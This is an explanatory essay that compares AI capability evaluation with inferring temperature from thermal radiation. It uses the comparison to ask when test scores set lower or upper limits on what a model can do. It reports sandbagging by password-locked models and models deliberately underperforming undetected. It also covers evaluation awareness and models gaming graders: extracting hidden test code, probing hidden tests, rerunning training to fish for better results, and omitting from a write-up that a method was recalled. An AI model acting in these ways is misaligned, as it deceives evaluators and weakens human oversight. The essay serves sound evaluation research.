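After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, and its score rose by about 35 points. One demonstration had now fully recovered the hidden performance of both sandbagging models. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so the "share recovered" was about 2.7. The demonstration must also have taught Oak something or brought out ability that the password did not. A tester who attributed the whole 35-point rise to sandbagging would have overestimated the sandbagging almost threefold.

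Some benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it, and the trusted Llama model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves. A rise after training shows that the model could score higher with training, but not that it was concealing anything.

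Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. A developer who wants to know how dangerous a model is can train it on a few good demonstrations and use the higher score, without working out why the first score was low. Detection still matters for judging whether the model or its developer is trustworthy.

Astronomers who know the effective emissivity of Venus can use it to interpret next year's infrared readings, as long as the atmosphere stays much the same. But with a selective sandbagger like Oak, the loss on one task is a poor guide to the loss on another. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks had almost no effect on its hacking score. Testers who had measured Oak's elicitation gap only on reasoning and programming would have had no reason to expect a larger one on hacking.

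### How realistic are password-locked models?

A password-locked model follows a rule that researchers trained into it, so it does not have to work out that it is being tested, decide that a low score would be useful and then produce a believable one. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative might have to do all of this in its thinking, where a tester could read it. In that respect, sandbagging may have been harder to detect in the auditing game than it would be in a real case.

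That advantage for testers may be shrinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model can do many more tasks without any thinking than earlier models could. It also reports that the model is better at following instructions about what its thinking should contain. When its thinking was about 1,000 tokens long, it followed them 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 hardly ever (1.7%).

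Removing the concealment may be easier in the laboratory than in a real case. A model with a reason to underperform might resist further training, but a password-locked model has no goal that the training would threaten. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their strong answers came from models specially trained for each task, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to recover. They tested part of this concern with very small models that applied simple functions to lists of numbers. Models locked from the start of training could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked later.

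Both studies therefore give good evidence that fine-tuning can recover a capability that a model has been trained to hide by following a simple rule. Taylor and colleagues made their sandbagging models from only one base model and used only tests with clear right answers. Good demonstrations may not exist for open-ended work such as research, and full performance is harder to define there.

### Underperformance on request

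Evidence from 2026 that models can underperform when told to is much stronger than evidence that they do so unprompted. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' accuracy on MMLU, then asked them to aim for particular lower scores. The models that were best at reasoning and following instructions were also the most susceptible to such requests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to, even by monitors built to catch sandbagging.

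One way to measure this loss is to ask the same question twice, once worded like a test item and once as a user might casually ask it. The forum post *Playing Dumb* describes this comparison on questions relevant to biological weapons. In sandbagging versions of GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy was more than 50% lower on the test-style wording. Ordinary rewording usually has a much smaller effect. The method would miss sandbagging in a model that also recognised the casual questions as a test.

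A model that intends to underperform does not always score lower. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed more when the situation described in the prompt was changed to make them more aware of being evaluated. On coding tasks, though, models stated in their thinking that they would underperform on purpose and then wrote correct programs. A tester who read only the thinking would have wrongly reported a drop in performance.

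### Underperformance without a request

The policy institute IAPS believes that sandbagging is already happening. Its *Evaluation Awareness* cites growing evidence, including work by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Taylor and colleagues also cite Apollo's work, but note that the scheming in such studies took place in scenarios that researchers had built for the purpose. Those scenarios show that a model can underperform strategically if the prompt supplies a motive, but not how often this lowers scores in ordinary capability tests.

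Pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra found little of this behaviour. AISI looked for unprompted sabotage in simulated AI safety research and found none. In Apollo's simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, did so in 36 of 100 runs. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a deployed model's output can be worse than it is capable of for reasons other than difficulty, although falsifying labels is not the same as hiding an ability in a test.

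The low figures are reassuring only to the extent that someone could have detected the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that deliberate underperformance would be hard to tell from lack of ability by looking only at a model's actions. The auditing game supports this, since people who spent 160 hours looking for sandbagging cleared the model that sandbagged most broadly.

### Recognising a test

A model can hold back selectively on tests only if something distinguishes them from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell the difference. They showed the models records of 413 test sessions and 333 real conversations, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. A record's score was the share of questions on which the model answered "test", so four such answers out of five gave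 a score of 0.8.

They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. This is the same kind of ranking measure as Gekhman and colleagues' K, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

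Some of this success may come from clues that have nothing to do with testing. All the models the researchers compared found conversations written by Claude models more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would account for none. The researchers corrected for part of this effect. They also note that a model could sandbag on their own test by pretending not to recognise other tests.

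Apollo also checked whether GPT-6 Astra notices tests without being asked, by searching its thinking for remarks that showed awareness of an evaluation. It found them in 41.1% of samples at a high thinking setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 made such remarks in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. The news site Transformer points out that GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so the true rate may be higher. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

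Recognising a test may also change what a model does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the hidden states associated with recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. OpenAI's data suggest that recognition plays a smaller role in at least one setting. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, had GPT-6 Astra continue them in a simulation, and counted serious misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the tasks, but when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown such awareness, the reduction was 57%. The improvement therefore can't be explained by awareness that the models wrote down, though they may also have had unwritten awareness that could explain it.

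These results all concern how models behave, and they do not show how much recognising a test lowers a capability score. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns against treating recognition as a single trait, so a model that is good at labelling transcripts will not necessarily act differently in a test. Where recognition does change behaviour, the direction of the error depends on what the test is for. A model that hides its hacking skill will score too low on a hacking test, while one that behaves well only when it recognises a test will score too high on a safety test. The same study describes such safety scores as "optimistic upper bounds".

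## When output overstates the hidden quantity

Short budgets, refusals and sandbagging all make a score too low, so the score can still serve as a lower limit on what the model can do. But Premise 1 also requires that the channel between the hidden quantity and the measurement never adds anything. That requirement can fail for both warm objects and language models, and the physical cases are easier to work through.

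### Reflected radiation

An opaque surface absorbs or reflects all the radiation that falls on it. By Kirchhoff's law, a surface with emissivity ε absorbs the fraction ε, so it reflects the remaining 1 − ε. A poor emitter is therefore a good mirror, and an infrared instrument pointed at it also picks up radiation from whatever surrounds it. If the surroundings radiate as a black body at temperature T_e, and ε is the same at every wavelength, the instrument's reading T_r is given by

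T_r⁴ = εT⁴ + (1 − ε)T_e⁴

Suppose a metal plate at 300 K, with an emissivity of 0.2, has just gone into an oven whose walls are at 400 K. The plate's own emission contributes 0.2 × 300⁴, or 1.62 × 10⁹, and reflected radiation from the walls contributes 0.8 × 400⁴, or 20.48 × 10⁹. The fourth root of the total gives an effective temperature of 386 K. About 93% of the radiation came from the walls, and 386 K would be 86 K too high as a lower limit on the plate's temperature. In deep space, with almost nothing to reflect, the same plate's effective temperature would be about 201 K.

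Subtracting T⁴ from both sides of the equation gives

T_r⁴ − T⁴ = (1 − ε)(T_e⁴ − T⁴)

The right-hand side is positive only when T_e is greater than T, so the lower limit holds as long as the surroundings are no hotter than the body. If both are at the same temperature, the reading is correct whatever the emissivity. Polished silver at 300 K would read 300 K in a room with walls at that temperature, because the radiation it reflects exactly makes up for its weak emission.

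A planet meets the condition because the space around it is extremely cold. Its star is hot, but the star shines mostly at shorter wavelengths than the planet does, so instruments can separate their light.

An engineer who knows ε and T_e can subtract the reflection and recover the true temperature. This works badly when most of the radiation is reflected. If the oven walls were at 400 K but the engineer believed they were at 405 K, the corrected temperature of the plate would be 232 K. If the engineer believed they were at 395 K, it would be 338 K.

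Krapez (2025), in *Multiwavelength thermometry without a priori emissivity information*, tested published methods that are supposed to find a temperature from measurements at several wavelengths without knowing the emissivity. Krapez invited 21 research teams to work out temperatures from calculated radiation data, and seven replied. In one test, the surroundings were a black body at 1000 K, and the teams received values for the total radiation, emitted and reflected, from two materials at eleven wavelengths.

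Both materials sent out less radiation than a black body at 1000 K would. A nearly black surface slightly cooler than the surroundings could produce that shortfall, and so could a much colder surface that reflected most incoming radiation. Because emissivity cannot exceed 1, the first material could be no hotter than 950.3 K and the second no hotter than 949.8 K. The data gave no lower limit. Even near absolute zero, the first material could have produced its data by reflection alone, with an emissivity of 0.234 at one wavelength and higher emissivities at the others.

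Only one method produced an answer. It gave 949 K for the first material, with a stated uncertainty of half a degree, but could not handle the second. Krapez points out that every temperature below 950.3 K fits the first material's data perfectly, so the data gave no reason to prefer 949 K.

### Warm air over Antarctic ice

Radiation measured from space can also overstate the surface temperature when something warmer lies between the surface and the instrument. Earth's atmosphere usually reduces the radiation that reaches space, but over the Antarctic Plateau, the high interior of the continent, the opposite happens for much of the year. Sejas, Taylor and Cai (2018), in *Unmasking the negative greenhouse effect over the Antarctic Plateau*, used 13 years of NASA satellite data to confirm that more infrared radiation escapes to space there than the surface emits. The effective temperature is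 then above the surface temperature, and the effective emissivity is above 1. This does not violate Kirchhoff's law, because the air also emits radiation and some of it is warmer than the ice.

Researchers disagree about which gas is mainly responsible. Schmithüsen, Notholt and colleagues (2015) found in *How increasing CO2 leads to an increased negative greenhouse effect in Antarctica* that adding carbon dioxide over central Antarctica increases the loss of energy to space. The usual explanation is that carbon dioxide radiates from the stratosphere, which is typically warmer than the plateau's surface.

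Sejas and colleagues attribute the effect mostly to water vapour much lower down. The ice is so cold that the air just above it is warmer. Water vapour in this warmer layer absorbs radiation from the surface and emits more than it absorbs. The air higher up is colder, but so dry that it absorbs little of the extra radiation. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, also absorbs radiation in the cold middle layers, and emission from the stratosphere does not always make up for the loss.

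Water vapour and carbon dioxide both contribute to the effect in March, when it is strongest. From May to September, water vapour alone produces it while carbon dioxide counteracts it. In October and February, carbon dioxide is the main cause. The effect disappears between November and January. Earth's overall effective emissivity is still 0.61, so the global figure does not show that the error is reversed in one region.

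### Guessing

On a multiple-choice test, a model can gain marks on questions it knows nothing about. If it knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest blindly, it will be right on a quarter of the remaining 60%, for a score of 55%. In general, if k is the share of answers it knows and n the number of options, the expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/n

This has the same form as the equation for reflected radiation, with 1/n in place of the surroundings. Solving for k gives the standard correction:

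k = (s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

A score of 55% gives 0.30/0.75, or 40%. This correction is more reliable than the one for the oven because testers know the background exactly, as long as the guesses are blind. If a model knew 40% of the answers and could rule out two of the four options on the rest, it would score 70%, and the formula would put its knowledge at 60%. Luck also affects scores on short tests.

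In a 2026 logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues, a small model scored 50% by answering yes to every question. Correcting for chance with two options reduces that score to zero, which accurately reflects the answers it gave. But the model's hidden states held much more information about which conclusions were valid. The 50% score therefore overstated what its answers showed while still understating what it could distinguish.

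### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are available with their answers. If the training data includes a benchmark's answers, which is called contamination, the model can recall an answer that it would otherwise have had to work out.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested four base models for memorized benchmark questions. Base models are trained to continue text, with little or no further training as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the right answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, together with the benchmark's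 own solutions, and in one problem it repeated the misspelling "examble". It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 80% of GSM8K.

To see how much the scores depended on these questions, the researchers marked every reproduced question wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | Original average | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong | Difference (points) |
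|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

This adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last, but it is very harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. On GSM8K it lowers ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the highest possible adjusted score was only about 20%. The published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 92% of the questions it could recite and 86% of the others. That suggests memorisation inflated its score by around five points, not the 74 that the adjustment removes. The inflation could be larger, since the model may also have learned from questions that it didn't recite in full.

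Experiments with deliberate contamination give a better idea of how much it inflates scores. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed 74 models that other researchers had trained on benchmark material in known ways. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions and on paraphrases, because a model that has memorised the wording should do better on the originals.

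Paraphrasing can also make a question harder for all models. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the gap they found in a clean base model. After this correction, training on the test questions added 18.7 points on average, while training only on the benchmark's official practice questions added nothing. The method missed models that had trained on the paraphrases themselves, but a comparison with newly written questions detected them.

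The same method showed little difference in contamination among 47 publicly released models. No model moved more than three places when they were ranked on paraphrases instead of the original questions. These models were mostly from the generations of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, so the result may not apply to models released in 2026. The result also doesn't contradict ERNIE's fall from first to last, since contamination changes a ranking only if some models gain much more from it than others.

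*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to leak than hard ones, so the hard ones keep more of their value. ERNIE is a counterexample. It reproduced 35% of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but none of HellaSwag, which is much easier.

Another remedy is to change the tasks. Qin and colleagues ran two models on 89 software tasks, then on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may have come from the new versions being harder, since Qin and colleagues had no clean model as a baseline to rule this out.

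Testing on new material avoids the problem more directly. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) tests how well models predict recently published text. But new questions can also differ in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to an article titled *GPT-6 Astra* on the technology site Noze. The old version had become too easy to separate the best models, so the 61-point gap should not all be attributed to memory.

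Contamination can also occur when a model has already seen a method it is supposed to invent. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to devise a new training technique. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-developed technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the best result, which achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for slower training.

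GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score. It built its method from a partial version of SDPO and searched the starting code for "SDPO", but did not mention the technique in its write-up. Owen and Bye conclude that most of its score came from memory. A reader who saw only the scores would think models had become better at inventing techniques, when the task had changed to rebuilding a known one. GPT-6 Astra still did not fully match SDPO, so its result is useful evidence of how well it carries out a known idea.

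Recalculating GPT-6 Astra's score cannot make it a measure of invention. For that, Epoch would need a technique published after the model's training data ends, and another for each new generation of models.

### Exploiting the grader

A model can also get a task marked as solved without solving it. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

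The result depends on how METR scores attempts that involve cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and normally counts cheating as failure.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
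| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can make the estimate too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The best correction is to fix the bug and run the task again.

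Some models seem to have learned the grader's rules in training. Qin and colleagues repeated an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of computer tasks with hidden tests. While working on 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. It did this on nine tasks (14.3%), and its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so on one. An automatic judge identified these cases, so the counts may include some errors.

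One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, with no vocal ranges given. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. In another task, the model considered a correction to a physics calculation, decided that its instructions forbade the correction, and left it out despite doubts about the physics. The task contained no such instruction, but the hidden test accepted the answer.

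The agents in Epoch's experiment inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the better ones, so that random variation looked like progress. Claude Fable 5 described the repeated runs in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The agents did not use a bug or any hidden information. Epoch could exclude the gains because it had the transcripts. A tester without transcripts could train with the submitted method several more times and use the average.

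Whether an exploit should count depends on the purpose of the test. Extracting hidden source code is little evidence that a model can write software, but it is relevant to whether the model could break into a computer system.

### Help from the test set-up

Testers sometimes make a task easier by accident. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Zero Energy has stronger security than AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models compromised it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

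A setup error had given the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network. Extra access can only make an attack easier, but the test doesn't show how much it raised the success rate. AISI could find out by correcting the error and running the test again. The success rate with the extra access is less uncertain, although a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of 12 successes in 12 runs.

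AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. Disabling safeguards is appropriate for measuring capability. The results would be an overestimate only if someone used them to predict what ordinary users could do with the public version.

### Strong and weak areas

A score can also mislead when every individual result is correct. Similarly, an accurate measurement of the Moon's total radiation gives an effective temperature above the Moon's average temperature, because the hot parts of its surface emit most of the radiation. It is a mistake to treat the effective temperature as the temperature of a typical part of the surface.

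Averages of test results can similarly hide weak areas. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's success rates on three groups of hacking tasks: 100% on attacking networks, 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% on evasion. The simple average is 84%, up from 77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but evasion improved by only one point, from 51%. For an attack that has to go unnoticed, the evasion score may matter more than the average.

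Although a simple average weights all scores equally, the choice of tasks can bias it towards a model's strengths, much as the fourth-power law biases effective temperature towards the hot parts of a body. Benchmarks contain many tasks that a computer can grade, and developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of these tasks and on 10% of tasks that need human judgement. Its average would be 50% on a job split equally between the two kinds, but 74% on a benchmark with four computer-gradable tasks for every one that needs judgement.

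Recent tests suggest that the difference is real. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements to include longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new evaluations of AI models, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

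This kind of overstatement is the easiest to correct when testers publish results for each area, since readers can then weight the results to match the work they care about. Reweighting doesn't help if the benchmark left an area out.

### Public benchmarks and safety tests

The same score can include some errors that raise it and others that lower it, so testers have to remove the ones that raise it before they can use the score as a lower limit. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right, and testers find that ten of the questions, all of which it answered correctly, were in its training data. Leaving those out gives 60 of 90, or 67%. Correcting for guessing then lowers the score to 56%. This is a reasonable lower limit if the guesses were blind, luck played little part and the testers found all the leaked questions. Better elicitation might still raise it.

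On older public benchmarks of short questions, overstatement is probably the larger error. Rewording the questions usually changes scores by only a few points, and models have had years to pick up the answers from the web. The inflation may be just as small for many models. Two of the four base models that Qin and colleagues tested lost less than two points even under the harsh adjustment. Still, readers can't assume that a high score on such a benchmark is a lower limit on what a model can do, because they can't tell from the score alone whether the model resembles DeepSeek or ERNIE.

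Scores on long tasks are more likely to be too low, provided testers catch the cheating. AISI's larger token budget raised the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks about sevenfold. But how testers treated cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate by an even larger factor, so a tester who missed the cheating could easily overestimate what the model can do.

Tests of dangerous capabilities probably understate what a model can do more often than they overstate it. Testers such as AISI build many of their own tasks, so a model is less likely to have memorised the answers. Refusals and limited budgets also lower the score, and sandbagging may too. Testers deliberately offset some of this when they disable safeguards or count refusals as successes. Zero Energy is an exception because a known error made the task easier.

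In a safety test, a developer who underestimates a model's hacking ability may release the model without safeguards it needs, whereas an overestimate may lead to unnecessary safeguards. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for comparing models' programming skills, but it is the less cautious choice in a safety test. METR published all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

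## What it takes to set an upper limit

Before releasing a model, a developer usually wants to know what it cannot do. If the model fails to break into a simulated company network, the developer would like to conclude that criminals could not use it to break into a real one. That conclusion requires an upper limit on the model's capability, but a score alone gives at most a lower limit.

Measurements of temperature have the same problem. The lower limit needs nothing beyond the radiation measurement, because emissivity cannot exceed 1. An upper limit also requires ε_min, the lowest emissivity the body could have:

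T_eff ≤ T ≤ T_eff / ε_min^(1/4)

No law of physics sets ε_min above zero, so its value has to come from knowledge of the material. A surface in empty space with an effective temperature of 300 K can be no hotter than 357 K if its emissivity is at least 0.5. If it might be polished silver, with an emissivity of 0.02, it could be as hot as 798 K.

### One unknown too many

Measuring radiation at several wavelengths looks like a way to avoid this assumption. At each wavelength λ_i, the measured radiation L_i is

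L_i = ε_i B(λ_i, T)

where ε_i is the emissivity at that wavelength and B is what a black body at temperature T would emit there. Measurements at n wavelengths give n equations, but there are n + 1 unknowns, because each wavelength has its own emissivity and the temperature is unknown too. An extra wavelength adds one equation and one more emissivity. Specialists call this the temperature–emissivity separation problem.

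Rival solutions are easy to construct. For any chosen temperature, dividing the measured radiation at each wavelength by what a black body would emit gives the emissivities that would make that temperature correct. For example, a surface at 900 K might have an emissivity of 0.80 at both 1.5 and 2 micrometres. A surface at 1000 K with emissivities of 0.28 and 0.36 would emit as much as the first at each wavelength, so an instrument that measured only those two wavelengths could not distinguish the surfaces.

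Krapez counted at least 101 journal papers on methods said to find the temperature without any information about emissivity. In his blind test without reflected radiation, he supplied data for two materials at eight wavelengths. Five methods gave an answer for material A and six for material B.

| | Material A | Material B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest temperature that fits the data | 878.1 K | 997.9 K |
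| Highest temperature that fits, if emissivity is at least 0.1 | 1,089.7 K | 1,285.2 K |
| Answers from the methods | 877.8 to 928.6 K | 996.0 to 1,037.7 K |

The bottom of each temperature range depends only on emissivity never exceeding 1, while the top depends on Krapez's assumption that it never falls below 0.1. If emissivity could be as low as 0.01, the range for material A would extend beyond 1,400 K.

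The temperature estimates for each material are fairly close together, but their agreement is not evidence that they are right. They cluster near the lower limit, and one method's estimates fall slightly below it for both materials, which is physically impossible. Another method uses a list of trial emissivities, and its estimate for material A rose from 885 K to 1045 K when Krapez changed the spacing of the values in the list.

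Krapez did not name a single true temperature for either material, because every temperature in the range reproduces the data exactly. He therefore used mathematics, rather than an average of measured errors, to conclude that the methods do no better than picking a temperature from the range at random. He suggests that such methods may have looked accurate in earlier tests because the researchers already knew the answer.

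Under a standard approximation to the black-body formula, measuring the same surface at two temperatures still does not determine either temperature, even if the emissivities stay the same. Eight wavelengths give 16 equations with only 10 unknowns, the eight emissivities and the two temperatures. But dividing one reading by the other at each wavelength cancels the emissivity and leaves only the difference 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. All eight wavelengths give the same difference, so seven of the equations are redundant, and the other nine cannot determine ten unknowns.

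The exact formula removes the redundancy in principle, but the rival solutions then differ by less than ordinary measurement noise. Krapez also ran a test with three temperatures, in which emissivity changed steadily as the surface warmed. The lowest temperature could be anywhere from 886 K to 1090 K and still match the data to within 0.01%. The data showed roughly how much the surface had warmed but not its temperature. In one solution it warmed from 900 K to 924 K, and in another from 1000 K to 1030 K.

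### Rough limits on emissivity

Approximate knowledge of emissivity can be enough, as Morgan (2004) shows in *Bayesian Estimation for Land Surface Temperature Retrieval*. Morgan treats emissivity as unknown between two limits and adds up the probabilities for every value in between:

P(T | I) ∝ (1/T) ∫ P(I | T, ε) dε, from ε_min to ε_max

Here P(T | I) is the probability of temperature T given the measured radiation I, and P(I | T, ε) is the probability of measuring I if the temperature were T and the emissivity ε. The factor 1/T is the probability assigned to each temperature before the measurement. Morgan derives it by requiring that two observers moving relative to each other assign probabilities in the same way.

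Morgan simulated 2,000 satellite measurements of land in six infrared bands, assuming only that emissivity was between 0.75 and 0.99 and temperature between 200 K and 500 K. The temperature estimates were about 0.3 K too low on average, with a typical spread of a little over 1 K.

The method works because thermal radiation rises steeply with temperature, roughly as the twelfth power of temperature at a wavelength of 4 micrometres and near 300 K. Going from the highest allowed emissivity to the lowest therefore changes the inferred temperature by only about 7 K, and combining several bands narrows the range further.

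About 4% of the simulations failed at first, and some gave temperatures below 100 K. Morgan recovered them all, most by assuming more measurement noise. The solutions are still not unique, and Morgan has no proof that the procedure always finds the right one.

The assumed limits on emissivity also have to be true of the surface. Assuming a minimum emissivity of 0.75 would give an upper limit of 121 K for a polished silver plate that is actually at 300 K in empty space. Krapez accepts methods like Morgan's because they openly use information about emissivity. He objects to methods presented as needing none.

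### Why failure proves less than success

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task at least occasionally under the conditions of the test. A failure proves only that it did not succeed on that occasion. To conclude that the model can't do the task, a tester needs a further premise about how much better it could do with other prompts, tools, training or computing budgets. If s is the score, free of guessing and leaked answers, and g is the most that better elicitation could add, then the capability C satisfies

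s ≤ C ≤ s + g

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it could solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model solves 40% when tested. If better elicitation could add at most 15 points, the model is below the threshold, but if it could add up to 30, the model may be above it. The test result is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on g, just as the upper limit on temperature depends on ε_min.

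A single success proves that a model can do a task, but setting an upper limit on its success rate takes many trials, even when the tester reproduces an attacker's conditions exactly, because a model that can do the task may still fail many times by chance. Suppose an attacker can make 300 independent attempts at a task. To be 95% confident that the attacker's chance of at least one success is below 5%, a tester would have to see the model fail about 17,500 times in a row.

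### Elicitation as a worst case

A developer can try to make g small by eliciting the model's capabilities so thoroughly that nobody else could do much better. The work required depends on whether the danger comes from the model's users or from the model itself.

If the danger is misuse, the testers' result is an upper limit if they are at least as good at eliciting the capability as the people who might misuse the model. That depends mostly on skill, time and money. Fifty specialists working full time would probably get more out of a model than a terrorist working alone, but they can't stand in for everyone who might work on it over the next five years. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict access if the result changes, but neither precaution works once outsiders have copies of the parameters.

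The other danger is that real use will bring out harmful behaviour that the model never showed in tests. Skilled testers are less of a guarantee here, because the model may be holding back. One approach is to remove the model's refusals, turning it into a "helpful-only" version, and then prompt it to do the dangerous task. For the result to be an upper limit, three things must be true:

1. The developer has thought of every plausible way the model might underperform.
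2. Training the model to help with every request has removed most of them.
3. Any that remain are unlikely.

The second premise is reasonable for a general reluctance to cause harm, which would also appear during helpfulness training if some of the requests were dangerous. It is weak for sandbagging, since a model could deliberately underperform only on a few important tests and behave normally in training.

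Supporting the third premise then requires ruling out sandbagging on other grounds. If a model couldn't think of a sandbagging strategy, that would be good evidence that it wasn't sandbagging, but GPT-6 Astra can already underperform undetected when told to. A developer could also look for suspicious patterns, such as a model solving hard problems but failing easier ones of the same kind, though this only helps on tasks whose difficulty for a model is predictable.

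Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task relies on different premises:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
2. The training penalises underperformance.
3. Training that penalises underperformance removes it.

The first premise can fail even if the developer divides the tasks at random. Suppose there are ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, and the model sandbags on only one. That task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, in which case the model is never trained on it. Something similar happened with Oak in the auditing game.

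The second premise fails if the model can do better than its teachers, as it could when Greenblatt and colleagues used weak demonstrations. Similarly, a grader cannot mark a model down for failing to produce excellent work if the grader cannot recognise such work.

During reinforcement learning, a model could avoid the best strategies, so that training never rewarded them. Developers could counter this by suggesting strategies and checking that the model follows them, but only if they know which strategies are good. Training may also fail to bring out some abilities because it would need more examples than the developer can afford, or because the abilities depend on learning over weeks of work, which is hard to reproduce in training.

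It matters less here if the training also teaches the model something new, because an upper limit can be too high and still be valid. However, a limit that is too high may lead a developer to restrict a model that was safe.

### Evidence about the remaining loss

The premise about g, like ε_min, needs evidence from outside the test. Models with known hidden capabilities provide some. If an elicitation method recovers nearly everything researchers have hidden in several different ways, it is reasonable to expect it to work on a model whose capabilities are hidden in a similar way. But researchers can check recovery only up to a level of performance they have already seen, so these experiments can't reveal an ability that nobody has ever brought out.

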